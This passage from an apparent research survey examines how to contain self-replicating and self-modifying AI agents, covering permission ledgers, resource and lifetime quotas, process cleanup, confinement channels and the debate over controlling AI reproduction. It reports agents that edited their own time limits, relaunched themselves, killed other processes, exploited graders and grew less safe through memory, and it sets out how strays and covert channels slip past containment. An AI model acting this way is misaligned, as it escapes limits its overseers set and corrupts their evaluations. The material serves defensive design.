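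The software version of this safeguard is more fragile. A constructor without instructions is useless wherever it ends up, but a program that gets out of its run will have the means to copy files and start processes on almost any computer. The safeguard therefore works only inside the run.

The "vitamin" idea carries over better. An agent that depends on a language model running on someone else's server can't function without access to it, even if the agent's code has spread to many machines. The owner can stop the agent by cutting off that access, provided the agent never receives a reusable key and can't switch to another model. An agent whose genome includes the model's weights doesn't depend on the server.

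The encrypted blueprint does not suit an evolutionary run, which needs altered candidates that still work. A run can instead let the variation operator change candidates freely and start only those that the trusted program has registered.

The guidelines are an untested design argument, since nobody had built a molecular replicator to try them on. Jacobstein also concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls.

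### Permissions that do not multiply

Some runs can't isolate candidates as fully as the broadcast architecture suggests. A self-modifying agent may need permission to spend money, use a database or contact outside services while it works. The run then needs a rule for what happens to those permissions when the agent has successors.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why approving each successor separately isn't enough. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and run one process. It produces two successors with harmless changes, and each passes a check that it stays within its parent's limits. If both inherit the parent's permissions, together they can spend 200 units and run two processes. The successors could also split a dangerous combination of permissions, with one able to read sensitive data and the other able to send data outside.

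Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger that the agents can't modify. For each budget, it enforces

amount already spent by the lineage + unspent budgets of all active agents ≤ original grant.

A broker outside the agents checks every protected action, such as a payment, against the ledger. The ledger handles four kinds of change:

- **Replacement:** the ledger deactivates the old agent and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never act at once. The successor can receive at most what its predecessor had left.
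- **Forking:** the parent loses its permissions, and its children divide what remains. Only one child can receive a permission that the ledger reserves for a single holder.
- **Rollback:** an agent restored from old code gets a new identity and new approval. It doesn't get back anything its lineage has spent.
- **Revocation:** withdrawing an ancestor's permission also blocks its descendants, including any that were offline at the time. The broker refuses their next protected action.

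For example, if an agent with a grant of 100 units spends 25 and then forks, its two children could receive 40 and 35 of the remaining 75. If the first child then spends 10, its replacement can receive no more than 30, even if it runs an exact copy of the original agent's code. Forking into ten children instead of two would not increase the lineage's total budget.

#### Copies with identical code

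The ledger gives every approved agent a new sequence number and records its parent, so two agents with identical code still have different identities. An unregistered copy has no permissions of its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead discusses tying credentials to an agent's current prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change cancels the credentials until the agent gets new approval. This would catch an agent that gives itself a new tool, but not an exact copy.

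Zhu and Wang compared their ledger with simplified versions of other rules on 32 cases, of which the correct decision was to allow 14 and deny 18:

| Rule | Correct decisions | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any agent whose session is still active | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| Reject any agent that has changed | 18 | Rejected all 14 legitimate cases |
| Revoke permissions along chains of delegation | 23 | Missed nine violations, including forks and rollbacks |
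| Check each successor against its parent's limits | 29 | Missed duplicated permissions and two violations involving ancestry |
| Full ledger | 32 | None |

Checking each successor separately is nearly perfect, but one of its three errors is the duplication of permissions that makes copying worthwhile. The ledger's perfect result shows only that it follows its specification, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the expected answers and the simplified rivals. They also interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and the system always recovered with exactly one active agent.

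The test closest to a real evolutionary run used code from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhu and Wang made one predetermined change with that system's editing tool and started the changed agent in a new process. The broker then accepted the successor and rejected its predecessor. Zhu and Wang did not run the evolutionary loop, so the ledger has not been tested on a population under selection.

#### What the ledger leaves open

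The guarantees cover only actions that go through the broker. A copy can use spare processor time, or write to a local folder that the broker doesn't control, without permission from the ledger. So c in the earlier model can still be above zero, although the extra copies can't spend money or use protected services. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends a request, so a real deployment would have to add that check.

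Each agent in the ledger has exactly one parent for permissions, even though a language model often combines several programs to make a new one. The ledger can record the other programs as sources of code, but they pass on no permissions, which avoids merging two sets of permissions by accident. Because the permission record doesn't describe the whole ancestry, an experimenter who wants to measure realised reproduction also needs the record of code sources.

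### The dispute over breeding and control

An exchange in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, concerns how strict these controls must be. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued there in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their main recommendation, according to a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that the reproduction of AI systems must remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

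#### The case for complete control

The argument has three main premises. First, imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Second, developers select AI for intelligence, which makes escape easier, whereas farmers select animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help them escape. Third, AI systems need some of the same resources as people, so a successful replicator would eventually take resources that people depend on.

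The premise about imperfect control is the weakest, because the advantage a candidate gains from a small gap in control may not make up for a poor score. The argument also supports complete control more strongly than centralised control, because fifty laboratories could each run a closed system without a common authority.

Boudry disputes the premise about intelligence by pointing out that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only has to choose moves, while coding agents are selected for writing software and operating computers, which are the skills that copying requires. The premise is therefore stronger for coding agents than the chess example suggests.

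#### The case that bred systems are domesticated

In a PNAS commentary that condenses his longer essay, Boudry argues that evolution produces selfish creatures when selection is blind, but that humans control the reproduction of today's AI systems and select for obedience and helpfulness. He concludes that these systems are domesticated and that the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. His main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which scores on human-chosen coding benchmarks largely determine which agents have offspring.

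The theory behind this safeguard comes from Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, which treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A process is less typically Darwinian when intelligent designers direct the changes, innovations pass freely between lineages, or designs change in large leaps. All three can happen in a search driven by a language model. But such a search also scores heritable variants and favours the high scorers over many rounds, so it still has much of what selection requires.

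A benchmark determines what the selector rewards, but it doesn't prevent a candidate from exploiting the score or reproducing by another route. The weakest premise is therefore that whoever sets the benchmark controls reproduction. A Human Progress article defines domestication by control over reproduction and calls house cats only partly domesticated because most of them roam freely. Control could also be partial in an AI run that has a good benchmark but a shared writable folder.

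Müller and colleagues also object that where anyone can copy and modify a model, many different users and companies select which versions spread. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, since thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without any central plan. He is right that having many breeders doesn't make selection blind. But his answer assumes that a person decides on each act of reproduction, which stops being true once agents can launch copies themselves.

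#### Rare failures that tests miss

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will inevitably evaluate them "phenotypically", by their behaviour rather than their inner workings. Such tests can miss rare failures, and a single failure might be catastrophic.

The middle step is sound. A candidate that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and it would then fail about 100 times over the next 100,000 uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble normal use and that the candidate behaves the same way in both.

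The weakest premise is that evaluation must depend on behaviour alone. This is plausible for large neural networks, but in many evolutionary runs the candidate is a short program that people and automatic tools can read. Reading the code may not reveal every failure, but it gives the experimenter more information than test results alone.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that the claim about phenotypic evaluation is "probably true, and not without risk", but replies that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. The comparison is reassuring only if the breeder controls mating, which a breeder can do with a fence and no knowledge of genes. Similarly, if a run gives candidates no means of copying themselves, its operators don't have to predict which candidates would use it. A rare faulty candidate can still do damage, but it can't launch copies of itself.

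#### How soon, and at what cost

Copying is a simpler trait than a general drive to survive, and self-copying programs took over many soups of random bytes within 16,000 rounds. Boudry expects self-preservation to evolve only after a very long period of blind selection, perhaps millions of rounds, and may be right about the general drive. Müller and colleagues argue that current AI systems can already copy themselves, so the ability would not have to evolve. Their argument is weaker on whether the copies would spread, because a system that can copy itself in a test still needs an environment in which its copies survive and multiply.

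In their reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits of new technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The appeal's weakest premise is that the proposed measures are cost-effective, because Müller and colleagues do not estimate their cost. Reserving reproduction for the trusted program requires little change in a closed search, since most such systems already work that way. The restriction is more disruptive for agents that have to launch other agents to do their jobs.

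Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. His remaining disagreement with Müller and colleagues is mostly about whether development runs are safely domesticated, as he believes.

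## Limits on resources and lifetime

A run that can't stop its candidates from starting processes can still limit how much each candidate uses and how long it lasts. In the model w = s + c, these limits cap c, the number of copies a candidate makes of itself, but don't reduce it to zero.

| Quota | What it limits | Copies it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Computation | Copies that are idle most of the time |
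| Memory | Working memory in use at one time | Small copies |
| Processes | Programs running at one time | Copies that run one after another |
| Model calls | Requests to a language model, or the money spent on them | Copies that don't need a language model |
| Storage | Disk space | Copies that fit in a small file |
| Wall-clock life | Time since the start, whether or not the candidate is working | Copies that get a new start time |

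An idle process uses almost no processor time, so it could wait for days without reaching a quota on processor time. Only a wall-clock limit would end it. Some runs need two clocks, because an agent shouldn't lose working time when its language model is unavailable. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which tests whether agents can build climate models, gives each run six hours of working time and pauses that clock during certain outages. A second clock ends the run after 18 hours of real time.

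A long deadline may never take effect. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes sixteen agents that each had 168 hours and a spending limit. Twelve reached the spending limit, four finished their reports, and none reached the deadline. The shortest session lasted 33 hours, so a process that agent left behind with the same deadline could have run for another 135. A run should therefore also end everything an agent started as soon as the agent finishes.

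### One process, or everything it starts

A resource quota has to cover a candidate and everything it starts, directly or indirectly. If the limit is instead 4 GB per process, a candidate can start sixteen processes that together use 64 GB without any of them breaking the limit.

Linux control groups can put a process and its descendants under shared limits. In an example from *Benchmarking Linux CGroup and Schedule Idle* (2026), the processes in a group may together use 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 1,000,000. Once they have used it, the kernel (the core of the operating system) pauses them all until the next period. Extra copies would only divide the same fifth of a processor between more processes. But this limits only the rate of computation. The group can use up to 4.8 hours of processor time every 24 hours, and the total keeps growing unless there is also a lifetime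 limit.

The kernel can also cap the number of processes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, a counter records how often a group or its subgroups hit this cap by default. An experimenter can therefore see that a candidate keeps hitting the cap, although the candidate may be running a large test suite rather than trying to copy itself.

A memory quota is hard to set tightly. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the memory use of coding agents on 144 software tasks. The agent's own software used about 185 MB, but tests and installations could push the total to 2–4 GB for a second or two. A limit near the average would kill agents during legitimate work. A limit of 4 GB avoids this but leaves room for about 21 idle agents, so the run also needs a cap on the number of processes.

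Stopping a candidate also means stopping all of its processes. In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) tested a supervisor that kills only an agent's main process. With three real coding agents, three other processes survived and held 525 MiB of memory. Muku's own supervisor, MemMux, left no processes running, nor did tmux, a common tool for running many terminal sessions.

MemMux lists each agent's processes once a second. When Muku made ten processes escape from their agents, MemMux detected all of them, but it would miss a process that escaped before being listed. Control groups don't have this gap. Zheng and colleagues explain that the kernel can kill an entire group, including processes that start while the kill is under way. Without this, a process that copies itself quickly could start new processes as fast as a supervisor removed the old ones.

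Muku avoids control groups because they need special privileges and don't exist on macOS. *Sandlock* (2026) also sets limits without them, by intercepting a program's requests to the kernel. It describes this as sufficient for buggy code but says control groups are stronger against hostile code. Evolving candidates need the stronger protection, because selection can preserve an accidental way around a limit.

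### Limits that a program could edit

The best-known failure of a time limit involved a system that automates machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when its experiments ran out of time, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, its experiment kept relaunching itself, and the number of processes grew until a person had to intervene. A third run filled nearly a terabyte of storage with saved checkpoints.

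*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' account of an edit that raised the time budget from two hours to four. The limits failed because the system could edit code that contained a time limit, and nothing capped the processes or storage. The fix is to have a separate program measure the time and let the operating system enforce the other quotas.

The incident is weak evidence that the system wanted more resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who points out that the system's coding tool passes errors to a language model to fix. If the error is a timeout, removing the timeout is an obvious fix. This explanation is convincing, but the limit has to withstand such an edit whatever caused it. In an evolutionary run, an edit that extends the time limit can spread if longer runs score better.

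The relaunching experiment copied itself, but this was not emergent self-replication because nothing selected it for copying. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports these incidents again and still describes the system as having minimal direct sandboxing.

Later cases have been milder. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a research agent 12 hours to write a draft, not counting pauses caused by usage limits. The agent kept its own record of the deadline, and in three of five runs it mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and extended the deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all times from separate management records, which the error did not affect.

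An agent in *ResearchGym* (2026) tried to clean up duplicate processes and killed every Python process on the system, including its own. It should have been able to see and stop only the processes it had started. In an evolutionary run, a candidate with the same access could stop its rivals early or kill the program meant to stop it.

An agent can still have some control over its time. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), the agent chooses a timeout for its code, but only up to a fixed ceiling. *Quine* (2026) runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes so that the kernel enforces their limits. In both designs, a longer timeout in the agent's own code would not raise the outer limit.

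### What a lifetime limit achieves

Suppose a process escapes its group and keeps running after its candidate has finished. Call it a stray. A cleaning program ends every process on the machine once it is 24 hours old, and until then each stray makes an average of 0.02 successful copies an hour. Over its life, a stray therefore makes

m = 0.02 × 24 = 0.48 copies.

Each of those copies also makes 0.48 copies on average, and so on. Including the original, the expected number of processes that ever exist is

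1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m) = 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9.

This is a branching process, a standard model of populations in which each member independently leaves a random number of offspring. If copying is equally likely at every moment, 62% of strays leave no copies, and about 1% produce a lineage of ten or more, counting the original.

With a 72-hour life, m is 1.44, so each generation is on average larger than the last and the sum no longer converges. The family still has a 46% chance of dying out early by chance. Otherwise it grows until something else stops it. The threshold is m = 1, which corresponds to a 50-hour life.

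A run may also keep leaking new strays. Let f be the number of new strays per generation, where a generation is one full lifetime. If the number present settles at N, it consists of f new strays and mN copies, so

N = f + mN, which gives N = f/(1 − m).

The table assumes that two new strays appear each day. A longer life then raises f as well as m.

| Life | m | Expected family of one stray | New strays per generation, f | Strays present on average |
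|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.24 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 24 hours | 0.48 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 48 hours | 0.96 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| 72 hours | 1.44 | no finite average | 6 | grows without limit |

Doubling the lifetime from 24 to 48 hours multiplies the average number of strays by 26. A limit just below the threshold for unlimited growth is therefore nearly useless, even though it prevents that growth.

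#### Assumptions that adaptation would break

The calculation assumes that:

- every stray copies itself at the same constant rate
- strays neither compete nor help one another
- the cleaning program ends every stray on time
- every copy gets a full new life.

Competition would slow growth as the machine runs out of memory or processor time. Adaptation is more likely to break the assumptions about copying rates and timely removal. A 24-hour lifetime limit fails once the rate passes 1/24 copies an hour (about 0.042), roughly double the original rate. It also fails if some stray copies avoid the cleaning program and pass on that ability.

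Even a rare change of this kind could matter. Two new strays a day, plus their copies, make about 1,400 strays a year. If one stray in 10,000 can copy itself fast enough to average 1.2 copies in its lifetime (m = 1.2), and its copies inherit that speed, the chance that a growing family starts within a year is about 4%. In Tierra, the reaper removed old programs throughout the run, but they had time to copy themselves first.

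The experimenter can make every copy inherit the original's deadline instead of starting a new lifetime, for example by rebuilding the whole machine at a fixed time. The rebuild ends the original and all its copies on that machine together. If a stray appears 24 hours before the rebuild, it and its copies grow to an average of e^0.48, or about 1.6 processes. With 72 hours, the average is e^1.44, or about 4.2. Because the rebuild ends them all in either case, a shared deadline has no threshold above which growth becomes unlimited. This safeguard fails only if a copy reaches another machine or survives in something the rebuild restores.

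### Removing old candidates from the selector

A selector can also have a lifetime limit, which ends a candidate's chance to become a parent but doesn't stop any process. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used one to search for neural-network designs that classify images. Their method, called aging or regularized evolution, keeps a population of 100 trained models. In each cycle:

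1. The selector draws 25 models at random, with repeats allowed.
2. The most accurate of these becomes the parent.
3. The variation operator makes a small random change to the parent's design.
4. The run trains and scores the new model, then adds it to the population.
5. The run discards the oldest model, however good its score.

The usual alternative to aging evolution discards the worst of the 25 models drawn. Training is partly random, so a mediocre design can get one lucky score. A given model has a 22% chance of being in a draw (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22). If a lucky model has the highest score and nothing later beats it, the usual method makes it the parent of about 22% of all later models, or roughly 4,400 in a run of 20,000. Under aging evolution, it takes part in only 100 cycles and produces about 22 children.

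A good design can still last by being inherited. One mutation, chosen 5% of the time, leaves the design unchanged, so about one of those 22 children is an exact copy. The run trains that copy from scratch and scores it again, so a design has to keep scoring well to stay in the population for long.

Real and colleagues compared runs with and without aging in five small-scale settings. Aging gave significantly higher accuracy in four, and the exception had extremely short runs. In the two settings with larger search spaces, every run with aging beat every run without it. The researchers also built a simple artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise in the score. Aging never did worse on this problem, and its advantage grew as the problem became harder. They called this circumstantial evidence that aging works by reducing the effect of lucky scores.

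Aging does not remove lucky scores from the record. The search still returns the most accurate model from the entire run, so Real and colleagues enlarged and retrained the best 20 designs from each experiment.

Later studies, including *Lessons from the Clustering Analysis of a Search Space* (2021), adopted the method as a standard comparison. Its advantage may not carry over to searches in which a language model writes the candidates. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of 30 fixed strategies for such searches, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. Aging also has no lucky scores to correct if the evaluator always gives the same program the same score.

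#### Archives that keep their best entries

Many archives don't remove candidates because of age. AgentDiscover's database keeps every candidate. MAP-Elites, a common design, keeps the highest-scoring candidate of each kind until a better one replaces it, so a candidate with a wrongly high score can stay indefinitely.

Dharna and colleagues describe two such archives that filled up with bad entries. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, but many of its prompts instead caused the classifier that judged the responses to misjudge them. ACES generated programming puzzles, but the language model that sorted them by skill relied on false descriptions in the code. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares responses, and hid the descriptions from the sorting model.

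Aging probably would not have solved either problem, because a candidate that reliably exploits the evaluator can pass the exploit to its descendants, which then earn high scores of their own. Aging works better against candidates that scored well by luck, but a run can also guard against luck while keeping its old candidates, by occasionally rescoring them on new test data.

### Small copies and long lineages

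Quotas favor candidates that use fewer resources to copy themselves. If a fixed budget limits copying, halving the resources needed for each copy doubles m. In the 24-hour example, m would rise from 0.48 to 0.96, and the expected family size from 1.9 processes to 25. The organisms in *Self-Replicating Language Models* also came to use fewer resources per copy over time.

Candidates that need little computation may gain an advantage even when they don't copy themselves. Real and colleagues found that their evolved image classifiers needed less computation than classifiers of similar accuracy from a rival method. They suggest that faster models may have become parents sooner because they finished training first, though they did not test this. Waiting for a whole generation to finish before choosing parents would remove this advantage, but it would leave some machines idle.

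Automatic restarts can also extend a candidate's life. If a supervisor restarts a dead process up to three times and resets the clock each time, a candidate with a 24-hour limit can run for up to 96 hours. The supervisor should carry the elapsed time over to each restart.

The selector also gives every new candidate a fresh quota, so a parent with many children gets more resources through them. Zhu and Wang's ledger avoids this by making descendants divide their ancestor's budget. In a run that starts from a single seed program, however, all candidates belong to the same lineage, so its quota is a quota for the whole run. That quota limits total use but doesn't stop one branch from taking most of the resources, so the experimenter also needs to cap each branch's share.

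Even a strict limit on processes does not delete the files they have written. In AgentDiscover, an agent's session ends when its time runs out, and a new agent takes over. The new agent doesn't see the old conversation, but it keeps the working folder, including the tools and notes that earlier agents left there. This is deliberate and helps the search, but a harmful tool in that folder could persist through any number of sessions, however short.

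## Keeping execution state from being inherited

Execution state is everything a candidate leaves behind by running, including any tool it wrote that remains after the candidate is gone. The safeguard is to give a descendant its parent's genome and nothing else. If this rule holds, every inherited difference between two candidates is in their genomes, so the archive records it.

Breaking the rule can make the selector choose the wrong candidate even if nothing copies itself. Suppose one candidate leaves a large computed table in a cache. A later candidate happens to read it and scores 90, although it would score only 70 on a clean machine. A rival that doesn't use the table scores 80. The selector favours the candidate that read the table, and whoever deploys it gets a program that scores 70. Rescoring both on a clean machine would reverse their ranking. The leftovers could also include code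 that makes copies. If something executes that code, c in the model w = s + c rises above zero.

### Where state survives

| Place | What a later candidate can pick up | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Scripts and half-finished results | Start in an empty directory |
| Cache | Stored results, downloads and compiled code | Use a new cache each time, or a read-only one filled before the run |
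| Shared database | Entries that other candidates wrote | Restore the original before each evaluation |
| Logs | Text that earlier candidates printed | Store logs where no candidate can read them |
| Agent memory | Notes, summaries and old conversations | Start a new session with an empty memory |
| Saved skills | Instructions and scripts meant for reuse | Delete them, or make them part of the genome |

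The standard remedy is to run each evaluation in a fresh environment. The trusted program builds a container from a fixed image, copies in the genome and the task's public inputs, runs the candidate, keeps only the permitted output and destroys the container. This is safer than cleaning up a used machine, because cleanup has to cover every place where a candidate might have written. The image must also be made before the run begins, because an image saved from a machine that has already run candidates will contain what they left behind.

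The Z80 soup had no such step, so whatever a program wrote into its partner stayed there. Many agent systems include it in evaluations but not in other parts of the run. In *EvoTER* (2026), agents that control robots learn from experience. The system compares its current and proposed skills in fresh sessions on matched tasks, but keeps the skill library from task to task. AgentDiscover evaluates a copy of each candidate in a separate container, but the agents that write the candidates inherit earlier tools and skills.

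Designers keep such material because it helps, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues measured by how much. They ran AgentDiscover five times and copied each run, including its database and working folder, at three points. In each copy, another agent read the records of earlier sessions and wrote guidance for the next one, while the original continued without guidance. The next agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of the 15 copies, compared with 33% of the originals. An experimenter could measure unwanted inheritance in the same way, by copying a run and emptying one cache or folder in the copy.

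A run can move useful material out of execution state and into the genome, where the archive can record each version and the selector can reject it. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a system whose genome is a set of skills. One agent attempts the tasks in its own container, and another reads the attempts and rewrites the skills. However, this system accepts every new version, because a noisy score could lead it to reject a good edit.

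Clean containers don't keep a fault in the genome from being inherited, though. An earlier version of the system produced a skill that exploited a defect in the grader, which accepted the values stored in a spreadsheet without recalculating them. The run passed this skill on by design, as it would any other. The fix was to make the grader recalculate every formula.

### Lampson's confinement problem

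The idea behind fresh environments is more than fifty years old. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson started from the requirement that a confined program be "memoryless", or unable to keep information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect data while serving the customer and hand it over when the program's owner calls.

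In an evolutionary run, the sender is one candidate and the receiver is a later one. Lampson's examples of leaks have close counterparts:

| Leak in Lampson's note | Counterpart in an evolutionary run |
|---|---|
| Memory kept between calls | A process that evaluates one candidate after another without restarting |
| A permanent file | A file in a shared folder |
| A temporary file that the owner reads in time | A scratch file that is visible to candidates running at the same time |
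| A message to another process | A message to another candidate or to a leftover process |
| The bill for the service | The score and the reported running time |
| Locks on shared files | The same |
| The program's effect on system load | The same |

Lampson sorts these leaks into three kinds. The bill is a legitimate channel, since the owner has to receive it. The effect on system load is a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. Nearly all the other leaks use some form of storage.

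Evaluating one candidate at a time and destroying its environment afterwards closes most of these channels. Storage disappears with the container, and a candidate that has finished can't slow the machine down for the next one. The score remains a channel because the run has to report it. If the score has six decimal places and a candidate can control the last three without affecting its rank, each score can carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). That is far too little to hold a typical program, and rounding the score to three places removes those bits.

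According to Lampson, forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient but impractical. A more practical rule is that any program it calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts that program. An evolutionary run needs the same rule for helper services, because a candidate has a memory if it can use a search tool or second agent that keeps a record of earlier requests, even if its own container is clean.

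Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This is a reason to destroy the whole environment, which removes storage that nobody thought to list.

### Replication that had to pass through the genome

*Self-Replicating Language Models*, by the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze, studies evolution under a strict version of this rule. Hintze's organisms are small language models, each running in a sandbox without network access or the ability to start other processes. An organism can write only to its own directory and can't read another organism's. It therefore can't access its parent's model file and inherits only a text.

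That text is the genome. The box, the environment that runs each organism, uses the genome to train a new model in an empty directory, then samples the offspring's genome from that model one byte at a time. The trained model is execution state, and the offspring has to build its own.

Inheritance through the text alone worked. The simplest ancestor, 1,791 bytes long, copied itself exactly in 14 or 15 of 20 attempts, but every copying error was fatal because it broke the code. Hintze then added comments, where errors do no harm. One mutant had a garbled word in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it.

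#### Exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92%

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze built a poor copier and let a population of 100 evolve from it. Each organism had the same computing budget B. Training its model used up C, and each offspring cost a further R, so an organism that worked could produce

k = (B − C)/R offspring, rounded down.

With B = 40, R = 1 and C = 15.6 trillion operations, the ancestor produced 24 offspring. The box pooled all the organisms' offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation, without scoring them. An organism could gain an advantage only by copying itself more accurately or with fewer operations.

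Only about 5.5% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, the average rate among working organisms was 92%. The population nearly died out along the way, with only 7 to 12 working organisms in each of generations 1 to 3. The improvement is explained by two mutations, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate. All 88 working organisms in the last generation had inherited both.

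Hintze could trace the change so precisely because organisms inherited only the genome. If organisms had been able to read one another's directories, an offspring might have obtained a better model without any change to its genome. However, Hintze studied only one population and ran no comparison with open directories. The experiment also shows that blocking other channels of inheritance does not stop self-replication when the genome contains the means for it.

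#### Selection on speed ended a population

In an earlier version, an organism's chance of becoming a parent depended only on its weight of 1/C, where C measured the resources it used to train its model. By generation 17, a mutant had lost the settings that controlled its training and barely trained at all, so it was selected in 99 of the 100 parent draws. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

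The rule heavily rewarded organisms for doing almost nothing. A mutant competing with 99 organisms that all run at the same speed needs to be about 9,800 times faster than they are to expect 99% of the draws, since 9,801/(9,801 + 99) = 0.99. An organism that skips its training can be that fast. The sandbox worked as intended, but the selector rewarded speed without checking that the offspring worked.

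A rule that counted both accuracy and compute avoided this collapse, although it still favoured extremely low compute use. In a single lineage under such a rule, the number of operations needed to make a copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, a reduction of more than 20,000-fold. The network lost its attention layer, which relates different positions in a text to one another, because a simple table of which byte goes where was enough for copying. A short story in the genome, which had no function, also shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

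#### Organisms that controlled their own mutation rate

The box sampled every model at the same *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. The probability of choosing byte v is proportional to

exp(z_v/τ),

where z_v is the model's score for that byte and τ is the temperature, fixed at 1. Fixing τ looks like a way to fix the mutation rate, but the model supplies the z values. If it multiplies all of them by five, the result is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and errors become rarer. Hintze asked other language models to write genomes for the box, and two of the genomes that worked multiplied their scores in this way.

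An organism could also raise its mutation rate. In another lineage, Hintze gave the ancestor a training program that varied one part of the genome, a table of 64 letters that controlled a simple block-catching game. The program trained the model on eight versions of the genome in which each letter of the table had about a 1 in 16 chance of being replaced at random. The model learned to give some probability to other letters in those positions, so its offspring's tables differed from its own in about four letters, while the rest of the text usually stayed the same. The rate was written in the genome and could also evolve. This lineage found a perfect solution to the game in 107 steps.

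Hintze designed that mechanism, but in a further experiment, 12 populations evolved to stop mutating on their own. The genome was the model's weights, and the model output a program that copied them and changed a few at random. In all 12 populations, mutations to the weights altered this program so that it no longer made the random changes, and every offspring then had exactly its parent's weights. The alteration spread because most mutations broke the copying program, and organisms that copied their weights unchanged avoided this.

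These organisms could alter their mutation rate because each one carried part of its own variation operator. A run that keeps the operator outside the candidates can't fail this way unless the candidates are self-modifying agents.

### Harm carried in an agent's memory

An agent's memory is harder to give up than a stray file, since remembering past work is often the point of the system. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured what else can come along with it. They had a coding agent work on ordinary software tasks for three rounds and summarise useful strategies. Then they tested how it responded to requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt:

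| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The underlying model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from text that the agent had written about its own work.

A second experiment used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback before, even when it was wrong for the new case. No model behaved unsafely when it had no memory.

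An agent's behaviour can change suddenly. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations and tested it after every tenth. Its behaviour was stable through the test at round 50, but by round 60 it had become much less safe. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds lead to high ratings.

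Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself helped only partly. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. Starting without the memory restores the original behaviour completely, but the agent loses anything useful it had learned.

Reusing tools also led to unsafe behavior. Agents first made a tool for a harmless task and then received a similar task in which security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. The tool itself was faulty in about half of these failures. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool unsafely, so scanning saved tools for faults would miss nearly half of them.

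These experiments followed single agents, so there was no population in which a trait could spread. They show that execution state can carry harmful behaviour from one task to the next. Whether selection would favour that behaviour depends on how the run scores agents. A run that scored them by customer ratings would probably favour an agent that had learned to give refunds.

### Exchanging environments that cannot be reset

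Some environments can't be reset. A news recommender, for example, changes what its readers like, and nobody can undo that change. For such cases, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) proposed *context swapping*, in which learners regularly exchange environments so that none keeps the one it has changed.

They tested this on *population-based training*, an evolutionary method that trains many models in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything those models have learned. The test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

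| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's reward by 1. It represents changing the world to make later rewards easier to get, which the designers do not want. The learners were therefore trained to consider only the current reward, and by that standard they should defect.

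The learners almost always defected without the evolutionary step, but often cooperated when it was included, especially in large populations. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2, so the selector copied the cooperators, even though no individual learner was trained to look ahead.

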